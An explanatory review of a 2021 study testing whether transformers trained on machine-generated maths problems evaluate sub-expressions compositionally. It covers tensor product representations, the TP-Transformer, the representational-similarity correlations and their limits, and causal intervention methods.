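# Compositional processing in neural networks trained on mathematics: the 2021 study by Russin, Smolensky and colleagues

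## The question, the two networks and the problems they were trained on

Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) reported in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* that two neural networks trained on maths problems had learned, at least partly, to evaluate the parts of an arithmetic expression separately and then combine them. The training material contained only questions and final answers, written as strings of characters, with no worked steps. Yet the vectors (lists of numbers) that the networks produced internally at an operator tended to vary with the intermediate result of that operation, such as the 20 produced by the first `*` in `4*5+2*3`.

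Russin and colleagues claim that the networks fall somewhere between a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for every problem, and a system that finishes evaluating each part of a problem before using the result.

### Compositionality and the 1988 objection

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of the parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. In `4*5+2*3`, the parts `4*5` and `2*3` mean 20 and 6, and addition combines them into 26. Anyone who knows the digits and the operators can evaluate an expression they have never seen. Linguists and philosophers have long used the same principle to explain how people understand new sentences.

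A correct answer does not show whether a system works compositionally. *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a 2024 review by Russin, Williams and colleagues, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form 100 sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. To tell them apart, an observer must either introduce a new word and see whether the speaker can use it in every combination, or look at the speaker's internal states. Most machine learning research on compositionality has tested behaviour with new material, but the 2021 study examined internal states.

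In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then known as connectionist models, lack the structure that compositionality requires. Their paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compares two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape. Its expression "A&B" physically contains the symbol "A", and a single rule, which turns anything of the form P&Q into P, covers every such expression. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". No part of the "A&B" node means A. The labels are only for the human reader, and swapping them would not change how the machine runs.

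The difference matters because of what Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. Anyone who can understand the sentence "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, but there is no reason to expect it if each thought is a separate node. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although a network might still serve as the hardware for a symbol system.

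The 2024 review by Russin and colleagues describes gaps that critics found in this argument. David Chalmers pointed out that it would also show that symbol systems lack systematicity. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbol system, and such a network would share the basic features on which the argument rests. Robert Hadley added that a programmer could write an unsystematic symbol system. These replies weaken the claim that networks cannot be compositional, but only experiments can show whether a network that simply learns from examples will become so.

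Arithmetic is a good domain for testing whether a network encodes the meaning of each part of an expression, because that meaning is simply the part's value. The meaning of a phrase in a sentence is very hard to state precisely, and therefore hard to check for in a network. Idioms also break the principle of compositionality, which holds without exception in arithmetic expressions. Since values can be close together or far apart, an experimenter can compare the distances between them with the distances between vectors.

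### The transformer and its attention mechanism

Both networks are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each symbol of its input and updates these vectors at each layer using information from the other symbols. Each network has a six-layer encoder, which reads the question, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the answer one character at a time.

Information moves between positions through attention. Each layer contains eight attention heads, which work side by side, and each head computes three new vectors from the vector at every position. The query vector encodes what information is relevant to that position, the key vector encodes what information the position has to offer, and the value vector carries the content that will actually travel. For all positions at once, the calculation is:

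Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results, so a good match gives a high score. Dividing by the square root of dₖ, the length of a key vector (64 here), keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and each position receives the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these numbers. The network learns which keys each query should match during training.

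Averaging can lose the order of the digits, however. Suppose that a head at the "/" in `3/7` gives equal weight to the two digits and none to anything else. It retrieves the midpoint of their two value vectors, which would be the same for `7/3` if each digit always had the same value vector. In practice, a transformer also adds information about position to its input vectors and has several heads and further processing in each layer. It can use these to tell the two fractions apart, but it has to learn how during training.

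### Tensor product representations

Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the 2021 study, had proposed a general way to keep such structures apart in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He described that work as having begun as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the fraction `3/7`, the digit 3 fills the numerator role and the digit 7 fills the denominator role. Each role and each filler is represented by a vector. A filler is bound to its role by taking the tensor product of their vectors, which multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second. The sum of all the bindings is the structure's tensor product representation, or TPR.

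A small example shows what this achieves. Let 3 be the vector (1, 2) and 7 the vector (2, 1). Plain addition gives (3, 3) for `3/7` and (3, 3) for `7/3`, so the order is lost. Now let the numerator role be (1, 0) and the denominator role (0, 1). Each binding becomes a two-by-two matrix:

```
        numerator    denominator    sum
3/7       1 0           0 2         1 2
          2 0           0 1         2 1

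7/3       2 0           0 1         2 1
          1 0           0 2         1 2
```

The two sums differ, and their parts can be read directly from the columns, since the first column of each sum is the numerator's vector and the second is the denominator's. Other role vectors would spread each digit over the whole matrix, but the digits can still be recovered exactly as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In this sense a TPR answers the 1988 objection, because it is a pattern of activity in a network and still has meaningful parts.

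### The TP-Transformer

Schlag, Fernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, built this idea into a transformer. Four of the six authors, Smolensky among them, later took part in the 2021 study. In their TP-Transformer each head computes a fourth vector at every position, the role vector, and multiplies it with whatever the head has retrieved:

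TP-Attention(Q, K, V, R) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V ⊙ R

The retrieved average is the filler and R holds the roles. The sign ⊙ stands for the elementwise product, which multiplies the numbers at matching positions in two vectors. It takes less computation than the full tensor product because it keeps only the diagonal of that product's matrix. With vectors of length 64, the full product would have 4,096 entries per head, while the elementwise product has 64. Schlag and colleagues could have used the full product on this task only by shrinking the vectors to a size that worked badly.

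Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix loses information. In the example above, the diagonals are (1, 1) for `3/7` and (2, 2) for `7/3`. These still distinguish the two fractions, but they are not enough to recover the complete vectors of both digits. The TP-Transformer can therefore distinguish structures, as TPRs do, but without their guarantee that every part can be extracted exactly.

Schlag and colleagues also argue that roles matter more as structures become nested. The expressions `(a/b)/(c/d)` and `(a/d)/(c/b)` show why. In a simplified transformer with only attention, the first expression leads the position of a to retrieve b and the position of c to retrieve d. A position in the next layer then adds both results with equal weight. It gets the same sum for the second expression, where a retrieves d and c retrieves b. Multiplying each retrieved vector by a role vector specific to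 a or to c removes the ambiguity. The argument is sound for this simplified network, but a real transformer has other heads and nonlinear steps that may also remove the ambiguity. The argument is therefore a reason to expect an advantage for the TP-Transformer, but the size of that advantage has to be measured.

### The Mathematics Dataset

Both networks learned from the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of machine-generated problems in 56 categories, called modules. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced it in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), basing it on a school curriculum for pupils up to age 16. Its topics include arithmetic, algebra, calculus and probability, and each module has two million training questions. A question is a plain string of up to 160 characters, such as `Evaluate (12/3 + 10/2)/3`, and the network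 must produce the answer, here `3`. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

The dataset pairs questions with answers without giving the rules of mathematics or the meanings of the characters. A network has to infer from these pairs, for example, that 2 is larger than 1 and that multiplication comes before addition.

The ordinary test problems, which Saxton and colleagues call interpolation tests, come from the same range as the training problems. The program that generates the problems keeps their likely overlap with the training set to about 2% at most, so a network cannot do well by memorising whole problems. A second set, the extrapolation tests, goes beyond the training range, with larger numbers, more terms or more steps.

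Saxton and colleagues trained their own transformer, which answered 76% of the ordinary problems and 50% of the extrapolation problems correctly. They doubted that it computed intermediate results. It scored 90% or more on problems with only addition and subtraction, and on those with only multiplication and division. When a problem mixed all four operations with parentheses, accuracy fell to around 50%, although the answers were no larger. They explained that a network can process a long sum all at once but has to work out a mixed expression in stages, and that this network had learned "relatively shallow tricks". Other failures supported this explanation. The network could add larger numbers than it had met in training but failed completely when a sum had more terms than those in training. When asked to add ones, it was correct for up to six of them but gave 6 as the sum of seven.

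These observations are evidence that the network has not mastered the rules of arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't compute intermediate results, because the network got about half of the mixed expressions exactly right, and Saxton and colleagues themselves say that these allow no shortcut. They also based their argument only on scores and did not examine the vectors inside the network.

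### What the TP-Transformer achieved in 2019

Schlag and colleagues trained a plain transformer and a TP-Transformer on all 56 modules together. The table gives the share of problems each answered correctly.

| Network | Training steps | Ordinary problems | Extrapolation problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 500,000 | 75.33% | 52.42% |
| TP-Transformer | 500,000 | 78.30% | 52.22% |
| Transformer | 700,000 | 77.42% | 52.00% |
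| TP-Transformer | 700,000 | 80.67% | 52.48% |
| TP-Transformer | 1,700,000 | 84.24% | 55.40% |

At the time, the TP-Transformer's results were the best published on this dataset. After equal training, it scored about three percentage points higher than the standard Transformer on ordinary problems. Some of that lead may be due to its size, since it had about 49 million adjustable parameters and the standard Transformer had about 44 million. On extrapolation problems, the role vectors made little difference. The TP-Transformer was 0.20 points behind at 500,000 training steps and 0.48 points ahead at 700,000. Neither network learned to apply the rules of arithmetic regardless of an expression's size.

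The 2021 study quotes scores of 80.67% for the TP-Transformer and 77.42% for the plain transformer, both after 700,000 training steps. The plain transformer that Russin and colleagues analysed had trained for that long, but their TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps, so the 80.67% score is not for the version they analysed. On the mixed arithmetic module, the one closest to the expressions in the study, the plain transformer they analysed scored about 61% and the TP-Transformer about 83%. Differences between the two networks in the study may therefore reflect the longer training as much as the role vectors.

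The 2019 paper also includes a first analysis of the network's internal representations. Schlag and colleagues took 128 mixed arithmetic problems, collected the role vectors that one randomly chosen head produced in the last layer of the encoder, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into 20 clusters by similarity. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. Where one fraction was divided by another, the assignment in the second fraction was reversed, so that a number in the denominator of a denominator was grouped with the numerators. This is mathematically correct, because dividing by a fraction is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. In another example, the "/" operator drew information from the digits of its denominator and skipped a numerator that stood between them.

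The researchers picked the informative clusters by hand from a single head, so the result is only suggestive. It also concerns only a digit's position in the expression. A network could separate numerators from denominators in this way without encoding the numerator's value.

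## How the study looked for intermediate results, and what it found

Test scores had not shown whether a transformer trained on maths problems computes intermediate results. Saxton and colleagues explained their transformer's mistakes in two conflicting ways. They took its failure on longer sums as a sign that it added all the numbers in parallel, without computing smaller sums first. To explain its mistake in adding seven ones, they proposed that it did compute smaller sums but could keep them aligned only when the numbers differed.

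Russin and colleagues looked for intermediate results in the networks' internal vectors. A network that computes `x1+x2` on the way to `(x1+x2)/x3` must represent that sum somewhere, and they expected to find it at the "+". They gave the networks many problems of the same form, recorded the vectors at each symbol, and tested whether problems with similar intermediate results had similar vectors at the operator that produces those results.

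### Two networks and six forms of expression

Russin and colleagues used Schlag and colleagues' trained networks, which were freely available online, and did not train them further. Further training on the test expressions might have raised the scores, but it could also have taught the networks new ways of handling those expressions. Any intermediate results would then have been weaker evidence about what a network learns from the original questions and answers. The study included the TP-Transformer because it held the record on the Mathematics Dataset and because its role vectors might help it represent structure.

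The researchers wrote six simple forms of expression, based on the dataset's mixed arithmetic module, so that they could compare the same operator across many problems. The forms cover a range of operations, and each contains clear sub-expressions. The table gives the share of problems that each network answered correctly.

| Form of expression | TP-Transformer | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
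| `(x1+x2)/x3` | 100% | 100% |
| `(x1*x2)/(x3*x4)` | 100% | 100% |
| `x1+x2*x3` | 92% | 38% |
| `(x1+x2*x3)/x4` | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| `(x1+x2)/x3+x4` | 100% | 100% |
| `(x1+x2)/x3+(x4+x5)/x6` | 96% | 98% |

For each form, they generated about 200 problems by filling in random single digits. A single digit is one character and so takes up one position in the network, whereas a number like 12 would take up two. They kept only problems whose answer was a positive whole number between 0 and 20, which avoided complications with negative numbers and carrying. They also spread the answers as evenly as possible over that range so that a few common answers would not dominate the comparison.

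The training data contained some problems of the same forms, but none of these exact problems. The networks therefore could not have earned their high scores just by looking up memorized answers to training questions, but the scores do not show how the networks reached their answers.

The plain transformer's 38% on `x1+x2*x3` is puzzling, because it got 98.5% of `(x1+x2*x3)/x4` problems right, and those also require multiplying before adding. Russin and colleagues did not pursue the difference, because both networks' vectors showed broadly the same pattern.

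They also kept the wrongly answered problems in the analysis. For `x1+x2*x3`, the plain transformer got about 124 of its 200 or so problems wrong, and the analysis still compared its vectors for those problems with the correct intermediate results. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes a search for the intermediate result 9 in prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" that used only prompts the language model answered correctly, 4,401 in all. Leaving out the errors makes it easier to find how a network works when it succeeds. The 2021 study's correlations are probably lower because it included them, since a network that gets a problem wrong may have computed a different intermediate result.

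### Choosing the vectors

The plain transformer's encoder produces 144 query, key and value vectors per symbol across all its heads. The TP-Transformer also produces role vectors, which bring its total to 192.

Russin and colleagues extracted vectors of all these kinds from every layer. The results were similar across kinds and heads, so they reported only those for the queries, which both networks have. An earlier test by Schlag and colleagues may explain why the choice of head made little difference. In both networks, they used a linear formula to reconstruct the full 512-number vector at a position in the last encoder layer from a single head's 64-number value vector, with little error. Each head therefore seems to receive most of the information at a position, rather than a specialised part of it.

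Unless otherwise noted, the reported figures come from layer 6, the encoder's last layer. The network computes that layer's queries from the output of the first five layers at each position, so information from the digits could already have reached the operators in any of those earlier layers.

### Comparing distances with differences

Russin and colleagues next tested whether the vectors at an operator vary with its result. For every pair of problems of the same form, they measured the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two vectors and the difference between the two results. If the vectors encode the results as the researchers expected, pairs with a larger difference between results should also have a larger distance between vectors.

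They measured this agreement with the Spearman correlation, which ranks the numbers in each list and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Four sums are enough to show the calculation: 1+3, 3+1, 4+4 and 2+1. Their results are 4, 4, 8 and 3, and they form six pairs. If the "+" vector holds only the result, as a single number, the distance between two vectors equals the difference between their results. The last column of the table gives the distances when the vector also holds the first digit, as a second number.

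| Pair | Difference between sums | Distance, sum only | Distance, sum and first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+3 and 3+1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1+3 and 2+1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3+1 and 2+1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1+3 and 4+4 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 3+1 and 4+4 | 4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 2+1 and 4+4 | 5 | 5 | 5.4 |

When the vector encodes only the sum, the six distances rank in the same order as the six differences, and the Spearman correlation is 1. If the vector also encodes the first digit, 1+3 and 3+1 move apart even though their sums are equal, and the correlation falls to 0.81 although the sum is still fully encoded. A correlation below 1 can therefore mean that the vector encodes the result poorly or not at all, but it can also mean that the vector encodes other information besides the result.

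The real test sets are much larger than this example. About 200 problems give roughly 19,900 pairs for each operator.

Neuroscientists use the same kind of comparison to study brain activity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain that researchers who compare distances don't need to match individual neurons in one brain with those in another, or with the units of a computer model. In a transformer, the experimenter likewise doesn't need to know which of the 64 numbers in a query vector encode the sum. Kriegeskorte and Kievit add that researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation when they cannot assume that the two sets of distances are linearly related. Russin and colleagues had no reason to expect that doubling the difference between two sums would double the distance between their vectors.

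Another method is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a number from a vector. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on a language model that writes out its working. At the equals sign of each step, the probes recovered the correct result 80 to 90% of the time in the best layers. A correlation can't be turned into a success rate like this, but it needs no extra training and shows whether neighbouring numbers have neighbouring vectors.

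### Matched and unmatched values

A positive correlation at the "+" could arise even if the vector had no special connection with the sum. For example, the vector might vary with the general size of the numbers in the problem, and so correlate a little with every quantity in it. Russin and colleagues therefore computed two correlations from the same distances. The matched correlation compares the distances between "+" vectors with the differences between the sums. The unmatched correlation compares those distances with the differences between the results of another operator in the same problems, such as the quotients.

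The four sums can also illustrate this check if they are the numerators of (1+3)/1, (3+1)/4, (4+4)/8 and (2+1)/1, whose quotients are 4, 1, 1 and 3. If the "+" vector holds only the sum, the matched correlation is 1, as before, and the unmatched correlation with the quotients is −0.24. A large gap between the two indicates that the vector follows the result of its own operator more closely than other values in the problem.

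In the test sets, the unmatched correlation is unlikely to be zero even for a vector that holds only the sum, because a larger numerator tends to give a larger quotient. The gap between the matched and unmatched correlations is therefore more informative than the matched correlation alone.

### What the digits encode

Russin and colleagues tested the digits before the operators. A network that has learned the meaning of "7" should place it nearer to "8" than to "2". The researchers first plotted the digit vectors from layer 1 of the TP-Transformer using t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The digits lay roughly in numerical order from one corner of the map to the other.

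The correlations supported what the map showed. The distances between digit vectors correlated with the differences between the digits' values at 0.440 in the TP-Transformer and 0.436 in the plain transformer. The unmatched correlations, with the values of other digits in the same problems, were only 0.086 and 0.087. Both networks had learned something about the size of each number from questions and answers alone, and they kept that information at the right position in the expression.

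This result was necessary for the main claim but not sufficient, because a network could encode the value of every digit without adding any two of them before producing the answer.

### What the operators encode

The same test on the operators gave weaker but similar results. The table sets them beside those for the digits.

| Vectors compared | Network | Matched correlation | Unmatched correlation |
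|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | TP-Transformer | 0.440 | 0.086 |
| Digits | Plain transformer | 0.436 | 0.087 |
| Operators, all forms together | TP-Transformer | 0.310 | 0.122 |
| Operators, all forms together | Plain transformer | 0.314 | 0.167 |

Vectors at an operator tended to be close together when the results of that operation were close together. This correlation was weaker for the results of other operators in the same problem. The gap between the matched and unmatched correlations was 0.19 in the TP-Transformer and 0.15 in the plain transformer, at most about half the gap for digits. A separate regression analysis found a statistically significant difference between matched and unmatched pairs in both networks.

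Russin and colleagues also computed 18 correlations for each network, one for each operator in each form of expression. The following table gives eleven of them.

| Form of expression | Operator | TP-Transformer | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(x1+x2)/x3` | `+` | 0.315 | 0.453 |
| | `/` | 0.565 | 0.539 |
| `(x1*x2)/(x3*x4)` | second `*` | 0.662 | 0.654 |
| `x1+x2*x3` | `*` | 0.132 | 0.251 |
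| | `+` | 0.502 | 0.381 |
| `(x1+x2*x3)/x4` | `*` | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| | `+` | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| | `/` | 0.147 | 0.171 |
| `(x1+x2)/x3+x4` | first `+` | 0.424 | 0.423 |
| | `/` | 0.510 | 0.459 |
| | second `+` | 0.353 | 0.411 |

All 18 correlations were significant in both networks, with p-values below 0.001. But with roughly 19,900 pairs, even a correlation of 0.03 would be significant in a standard test, so the sizes of the correlations are more informative. They range from 0.13 to 0.66. The 18 values average about 0.40 for the TP-Transformer and 0.43 for the plain transformer, higher than the figures for all forms together. The combined figures may be lower because they pool expressions whose results cover very different ranges.

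Some of these operators, such as the "/" in `(x1+x2)/x3`, produce the final answer rather than an intermediate result. A high correlation there might mean only that the encoder has already computed the answer. Operators whose results the network still has to use provide better evidence. In `(x1+x2)/x3+x4`, the quotient is an intermediate result, and its correlation at the "/" is higher than that of the final answer at the second "+" in both networks. The two divisions in `(x1+x2)/x3+(x4+x5)/x6` also had correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. These vectors are therefore very unlikely to track only the final answer.

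The weakest results come from the two forms that combine addition and multiplication. In `(x1+x2*x3)/x4`, no correlation exceeds 0.30, even though the plain transformer solved 98.5% of these problems. For `x1+x2*x3`, the TP-Transformer gave far more correct answers than the plain transformer, but its correlation at the "*" was only about half as high. High accuracy therefore did not always come with a high correlation. The networks may have encoded these products in a way that the distances do not capture, or may have reached many of the answers without computing the products separately.

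Schlag and colleagues had designed the TP-Transformer to represent structure more explicitly, and it had trained for more than twice as long as the other network. Yet each network had the higher correlation in nine of the 18 cases, so by this measure the role vectors did not make the intermediate results clearer.

### How the information spreads and changes

The vectors at other symbols also correlated with intermediate results. In `(x1+x2)/x3`, the sum is the result of the whole sub-expression `(x1+x2)`, so Russin and colleagues expected to find some information about it at the digits and parentheses as well as at the "+". The correlation between the vectors at such symbols and the result of their sub-expression was 0.201 in the TP-Transformer and 0.189 in the plain transformer. Part of this correlation could come from the digits themselves, since a larger digit tends to go with a larger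 sum.

The researchers then examined the correlations at every position of a longer expression in the last encoder layer of the TP-Transformer. The correlation with each intermediate result was highest at the matching operator and was also raised across the rest of its sub-expression. The boundaries were not sharp, however. Vectors within `(x1+x2)` correlated most strongly with that sum, but they also correlated with the quotient after division by `x3` and with the value of the whole expression.

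The most suggestive finding is the order in which these traces appear. In `(x1+x2)/x3+x4`, the vectors at the "/" in the first layer of the TP-Transformer varied with the sum `x1+x2`. In later layers they varied strongly with the quotient `(x1+x2)/x3`. A person working by hand would calculate the two values in the same order, because the division needs the sum.

The early trace of the sum, which is labeled "first layer", presumably comes from vectors the network produced after a first round of attention. A transformer normally computes the queries of its very first layer before any information has moved between positions, so the vector at the "/" cannot yet depend on the digits around it.

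A general sensitivity to large numbers could explain a single correlation more easily than this change across the layers. The change resembles a calculation in stages, in which the sum reaches the "/" and the quotient then replaces it. But the evidence is still correlational, because the researchers did not alter the sum inside the network to see whether the quotient changed with it.

### A partly compositional process

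Russin and colleagues concluded that both networks evaluate sub-expressions separately "to a surprising extent". They described the networks' processing as partly compositional, somewhere between using a lookup table and evaluating each part perfectly in turn.

Russin, Smolensky and colleagues gave two reasons for not calling the networks perfectly compositional. The correlations were imperfect, and traces of each intermediate result appeared outside its own sub-expression. They also thought the vectors probably hold more than one quantity. For example, the vector at a "+" might encode the sum and the two numbers being added, in which case a suitable decoder could recover all three.

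Russin and colleagues connected this imperfect separation with the networks' poor results on extrapolation problems. A system that had fully learned the rules of arithmetic could apply them to larger numbers and longer expressions, and the researchers suggested that incomplete compositionality may have prevented the two networks from doing so. All their test problems used single digits and short expressions, so they did not observe whether the traces of intermediate results weaken when the networks begin to fail.

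## Whether the evidence shows that the networks compute part by part

In both networks, problems with similar sums tended to have similar vectors at the "+". A network that adds the two numbers there would produce this pattern, but so would one that only copies the two digits to the "+" without working out their sum separately. Russin and colleagues' correlations for sums do not distinguish between these two possibilities. Their correlations for quotients are better evidence, though still indirect.

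### Vectors that hold only the digits

The sums 1+3, 3+1, 4+4 and 2+1 show how a copying network would pass the test. In this imaginary network, the "+" vector consists of just the two digits, so the vector for 1+3 is (1, 3). The figures below illustrate this network and do not come from the 2021 study.

| Pair | Difference between sums | Distance between digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1+3 and 3+1 | 0 | 2.8 |
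| 1+3 and 2+1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 3+1 and 2+1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1+3 and 4+4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 3+1 and 4+4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2+1 and 4+4 | 5 | 3.6 |

The Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 0.81, although no vector contains a sum. Problems with very different sums must also have different digits, so the distances follow the sums even though nothing has been added. The effect does not depend on the tiny sample of four sums. For a long list of random sums, in which the differences between digits follow a bell curve, the correlation would be about 0.65. The study's figures at the "+" in `(x1+x2)/x3` were 0.315 and 0.453, so copied digits could easily account for them.

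The copying network would also pass the check against unmatched values. If the four sums are the numerators of fractions with the quotients 4, 1, 1 and 3, the distances between its "+" vectors correlate at only 0.04 with the differences between the quotients. The check shows that a vector holds more about its own part of the expression than about the rest, but not that the network has combined the numbers in that part.

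Russin and colleagues acknowledged that a "+" vector may contain the two digits as well as their sum, but it might contain only the digits.

Attention could also produce something close to a sum with very little computation. Both networks place the digits roughly in numerical order, so a head that gives equal weight to the two digits beside a "+" retrieves a point about halfway between them. This midpoint rises and falls with the sum. Whether that counts as computing the sum is partly a matter of definition. But the midpoint of two numbers does not determine their product or quotient, so products and quotients are a harder test.

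### Why the quotients are better evidence

Copying digits explains the results for division less well than those for addition. If the vector at the "/" held all three digits and nothing else in the same four problems, the distances between the vectors would have a correlation of 0.26 with the differences between the quotients, compared with 0.81 for the sums. If the real networks only copied digits, their correlations should probably have been lower for division than for addition, but they were higher in the two longest forms of expression.

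The simplest form, `(x1+x2)/x3`, is less informative than its correlations of 0.565 and 0.539 suggest. The quotient is the final answer in this form. Two single digits add up to at most 18, so the answer can exceed 9 only when `x3` is 1, which makes it equal to the sum. Since the researchers spread the answers as evenly as they could over a range up to 20, the sum and the final answer must have been the same number in many of their problems.

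The best cases are the divisions in `(x1+x2)/x3+x4` and `(x1+x2)/x3+(x4+x5)/x6`, where the network still has to add something to the quotient. Their correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. A copying network could match these correlations if it spaced the digits logarithmically, since logarithms turn division into subtraction. Russin and colleagues did not report how evenly the networks space the digits, so this explanation remains possible, but it needs an assumption that copying did not need to explain the sums.

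A more selective comparison would distinguish copying the digits from adding them. The problems 2+5 and 4+3 have the same sum, while 2+5 and 4+7 have sums of 7 and 11. In both pairs, the first digits differ by 2, and so do the second digits. A vector that holds only the digits therefore gives both pairs the same distance, about 2.8. A vector that holds only the sum gives distances of 0 and 4, and a vector that holds both the digits and the sum puts the first pair closer together than the second. The problems 1+5, 3+3 and 3+7 would also work.

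The same idea works for division, with pairs such as (5+3)/4 and (1+5)/3, which both equal 2. Each form had about 200 problems, and two single digits have only 19 possible sums, so the existing test sets must contain many pairs with equal sums. Comparing them would require no new training or problems.

### The size and reliability of the correlations

The overall correlations at the operators are modest, at about 0.31. The square of that is roughly 0.10, so differences between results account for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking of distances. However, the correlation for the digits was only 0.44, although the networks receive the digits directly. The method therefore gives low figures even for information that the networks have.

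The p-values make the correlations look more certain than they are. A standard test treats the pairs of problems as independent, but each problem is in about 199 pairs, and one unusual vector affects all of those distances. A better method would shuffle the results among the problems many times and count how often chance produces a correlation at least as high.

If the data counted as only 200 independent observations, a rough worst case, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.23 to reach the study's threshold of 0.001. Of the 36 correlations for single operators, 30 would still pass. The other six all belong to `x1+x2*x3` and `(x1+x2*x3)/x4`, the two forms that mix addition with multiplication.

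Russin and colleagues did not report the same measurements for an untrained network. Its correlations might not be zero, even though it has learned nothing about numbers, because attention with random settings still carries some information from the digits to the "+". Problems that share a digit would then tend to have closer vectors, and they also tend to have closer sums. Subtracting the untrained network's correlations would show how much of each correlation comes from training.

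### Does imperfect compositionality explain the failures on harder problems?

Russin and colleagues did not test their suggestion that incomplete compositionality caused the networks' failures on extrapolation problems. Even on short expressions, accuracy did not rise and fall with the correlations, so weak correlations probably don't explain failures elsewhere.

A network's failures also don't reliably show how it works internally. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) point out that a system built to be compositional can still generalise badly. Their example is a program that represents colour and shape separately but assigns a very low probability to blue things. It may label a blue circle as red even though it combines colour and shape compositionally.

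McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, suggest another reason why a network might represent familiar combinations compositionally but fail on new ones. In word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, the program could not have learned the right position for its vector, however orderly the other vectors were.

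The direct test would be to measure whether the correlations weaken on the harder problems. It would be easier to start by comparing the plain transformer's correct and wrong answers on `x1+x2*x3` (about 76 and 124), because those problems all have the same form. If the correlation were clearly higher for the correct answers, that would link the intermediate results to success.

### Changing the vectors inside a network

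Even a perfect correlation would not show that the network uses the information. To test that, an experimenter has to change a vector and see whether the answer changes as predicted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this method, called an interchange intervention, with a network that adds x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x+y and stores the sum in a certain place. The experimenter runs the network on other numbers, x' and y', copies what is stored there, and inserts it into the same place in the original run. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes x'+y'+z.

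In the 2021 networks, an experimenter could take the "+" vector from `(2+4)/3` and insert it into `(5+4)/3`. If the division uses a sum stored at the "+", the answer should change from 3 to 2. But a network that keeps the digits at the "+" and adds them later would also change its answer to 2. Swapping the whole vector therefore shows where the network gets its information, but not whether that information is stored as a sum or as digits. For a quotient, the experimenter could swap a much smaller part of the vector at the "/". If a single entry were enough to transfer the quotient, the network would already have done the division.

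In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran swaps of this kind on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They first trained the model further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They could locate and swap each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11.

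In between, swapping the sum of the first two numbers worked for only some inputs. It worked better than swapping the sum of any other two, probably because the model reads from left to right. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model does not move through the stages of the calculation in clear steps, and that its internal state at a given layer depends on the input. These results resemble the blurred boundaries in the 2021 study, but they come from causal evidence. However, each swap covered 64 to 256 dimensions, which leaves room for both numbers as well as their sum, so even complete success would not have answered the objection about copied digits.

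Lepori and colleagues instead removed parts of networks. They trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. They searched for a small set of connections that handled only "inside" or only "touching". If a network handles the two rules separately, removing the connections for one should leave the other largely intact. In many networks it did, though the separation was rarely perfect. These experiments used images and sentences, but a similar test could check whether removing some connections stops a network from dividing but not from adding.

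Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to alter how language models carry digits when adding numbers, by changing the models' internal vectors. The results did not support a simple account of where carrying happens, but the paper cautions that the information may still be present. A network can keep the same information in several places, so changing it in one place may have no effect.

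### Replacing the input vectors with tensor products

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, went beyond single swaps and replaced nearly everything that a network had encoded about a problem. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the fillers and roles in the input. It then fits a TPR to the network's vectors, in the form

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each fᵢ is a filler vector, each rᵢ is the vector of its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix W stretches and rotates the sum, and the vector b shifts it, to fit the network's coordinates. The researchers adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the original vectors. They then replace those vectors with the formula's output and count how often the network still answers correctly.

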